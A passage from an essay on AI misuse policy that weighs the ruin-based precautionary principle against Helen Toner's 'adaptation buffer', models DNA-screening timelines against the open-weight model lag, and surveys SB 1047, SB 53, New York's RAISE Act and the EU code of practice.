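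They meant the rule to apply only to harm that could spread through the whole system and destroy it permanently. They left nuclear power to ordinary risk management because the damage from an accident stays mostly in one region. But they also wanted severe limits on genetically modified crops, which many scientists considered far too strict. Because the rule forbids any chance of ruin, it gives great power to whoever decides that such a chance exists.

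Ruin is certain in the long run only if the danger persists. If the chance of ruin is 1% this year and halves every year after that, the chance that it ever happens is about 2%. Restrictions that hold for a decade while defences improve might therefore achieve most of what a permanent ban would.

Most biological attacks also fall short of ruin in this sense, since humanity would survive even a pandemic that killed tens of millions of people. A clearer candidate is mirror bacteria, which Hendrycks and colleagues mention. They would be built from mirror-image versions of the usual molecules, and immune systems might fail to recognise them. Nobody has made one, and leading researchers have called for a halt to work towards it. The ruin argument is strong for harms like this. For most other misuse of AI, Sunstein and Weitzman provide better reasons for caution, because they also take the drawbacks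 of restrictions into account.

### Toner's adaptation buffer

Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, takes a position between the two camps. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, she accepts that advanced AI could make devastating attacks much easier, that somebody will attempt them, and that even one could kill thousands or millions of people. But she thinks trying to keep such models scarce forever would be ineffective and oppressive.

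Her reason is that the cost of reaching any fixed level of AI ability falls quickly. A task that once needed one of the world's largest computing clusters may run on a powerful home computer a couple of years later. A government can keep track of the few companies at the frontier, because each new leading model costs more to build than the last, but helping someone make a biological weapon takes only a fixed level of ability. She compares a lasting ban to nuclear controls in a world where bombs needed less uranium every year, until inspectors had to watch anyone who owned a large enough plot of soil.

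Toner calls the time between an ability's first appearance and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". During this period, a society knows roughly what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. For biology she suggests screening DNA orders, stockpiling protective equipment, monitoring disease, and developing drugs that work against many pathogens. She is not a biosecurity expert and presents these as a sketch. She would lengthen the buffer by forecasting dangerous abilities earlier and by delaying open releases, so she supports restricted access as a way to gain time to prepare.

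Anthropic's Project Glasswing already gives some software defenders a head start of this kind. Kapoor and Narayanan describe it as important but insufficient. They and Toner therefore agree on much in practice, though she puts more emphasis on how bad a single attack could be.

She also says that her strategy might fail. Someone could find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much more dangerous, several threats could arrive at once, or the buffer could be too short.

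### Four months against three years

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in 2026 that the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months. This figure is an average across general abilities. The lag in biology could be longer if developers of open models leave dangerous papers out of the training data, or shorter if someone retrains an open model on those papers.

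Toner recommends screening DNA orders, as do Kapoor and Narayanan, and the stricter American screening standard shows how long this can take. The government issued the standard in October 2023 and gave companies 36 months, until October 2026, to comply. If officials had issued it only when a dangerous ability first appeared, open models would have acquired that ability after four months, and the screening would have arrived 32 months after that.

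Starting earlier and delaying open releases both shorten this gap. The table assumes that the screening takes 36 months to build and is fully effective once it starts.

| When work on the screening starts | Gap with a 4-month lag | Gap if open releases wait another year |
|---|---|---|
| When the ability appears | 32 months | 20 months |
| One year before | 20 months | 8 months |
| Two years before | 8 months | None |

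In this case, a year of warning would help as much as a year of delay, without restricting anyone. But either helps only if officials use the extra time. If they responded to a one-year delay by finishing the screening a year late, the gap would still be 32 months.

The value of closing the gap depends on the risk while it lasts. If the chance of an epidemic that kills a million people is 0.5% per year, an average of 5,000 people would die in each unprotected year. Delaying open releases by a year would prevent those deaths, but a government would have to weigh that benefit against what researchers, companies and patients lose by waiting. If the chance were one in 100,000, the same delay would save ten lives on average and would be hard to justify.

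This defence took three years under ordinary politics, and people can work faster in an emergency. The 100-day target for new vaccines is shorter than the four-month lag, but the 100 days start when somebody identifies the disease, so a laboratory can't finish the vaccine during the buffer. It can build the factories and test the general method, but that also takes years.

Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that resilience is slow to build because it needs laws, money and cooperation among many agencies, and they think the United States has become bad at all of these. A restriction on a few companies may need only an order from the president. They conclude that the government should get better at ordinary policymaking. That is good advice, but the slowness they describe weakens their case against restrictions in the short run. The few months that a restriction can gain are worth more to a government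 that needs three years to build a defence than to one that needs six months.

### What the law asks of developers

Lawmakers have had to choose between asking developers for reasonable precautions and setting a limit on the probability of catastrophe. So far none of the main laws on advanced models sets such a limit.

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have placed a general duty on developers to take reasonable care to avoid an unreasonable risk of severe harm, but the governor vetoed it. Kapoor and Narayanan recall that the bill united opponents, some with commercial motives and others who thought the state had not justified its authority.

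The state's later law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and relies mainly on disclosure. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. OpenAI's governance framework uses similar figures. These figures measure the size of the harm, but the law doesn't specify how unlikely that harm must be. Large developers must publish how they assess and reduce such risks, follow what they publish, and report serious incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. A developer could comply while promising only "significant obstacles" to misuse, as Anthropic did in 2025.

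New York's legislature first passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It would have banned releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as 100 deaths or serious injuries. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on changes with the legislature. The final version, which takes effect in January 2027, drops the ban and follows California's approach, but sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents.

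The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closest to requiring a probability. Developers can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories with the most capable models agree to estimate how likely and how severe the main risks are, decide in advance what level they will accept, leave a margin for error, and hold back a model whose risks are unacceptable. But they may express the estimate in words or as a score, and they choose the acceptable level themselves.

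These laws suit harms that a company can pay for or correct. The threat of a fine or lawsuit gives a developer a reason to prevent a $1 billion cyberattack, and investigators can find out afterwards whether the developer followed its own rules. That threat adds little incentive to prevent a pandemic, because the damage would exceed everything the company owns. European regulators can order a company to restrict or withdraw a model that poses a serious systemic risk before anyone is hurt. But neither they nor the developers have agreed on whether a one in 1,000 chance of contributing to an epidemic would be too high.
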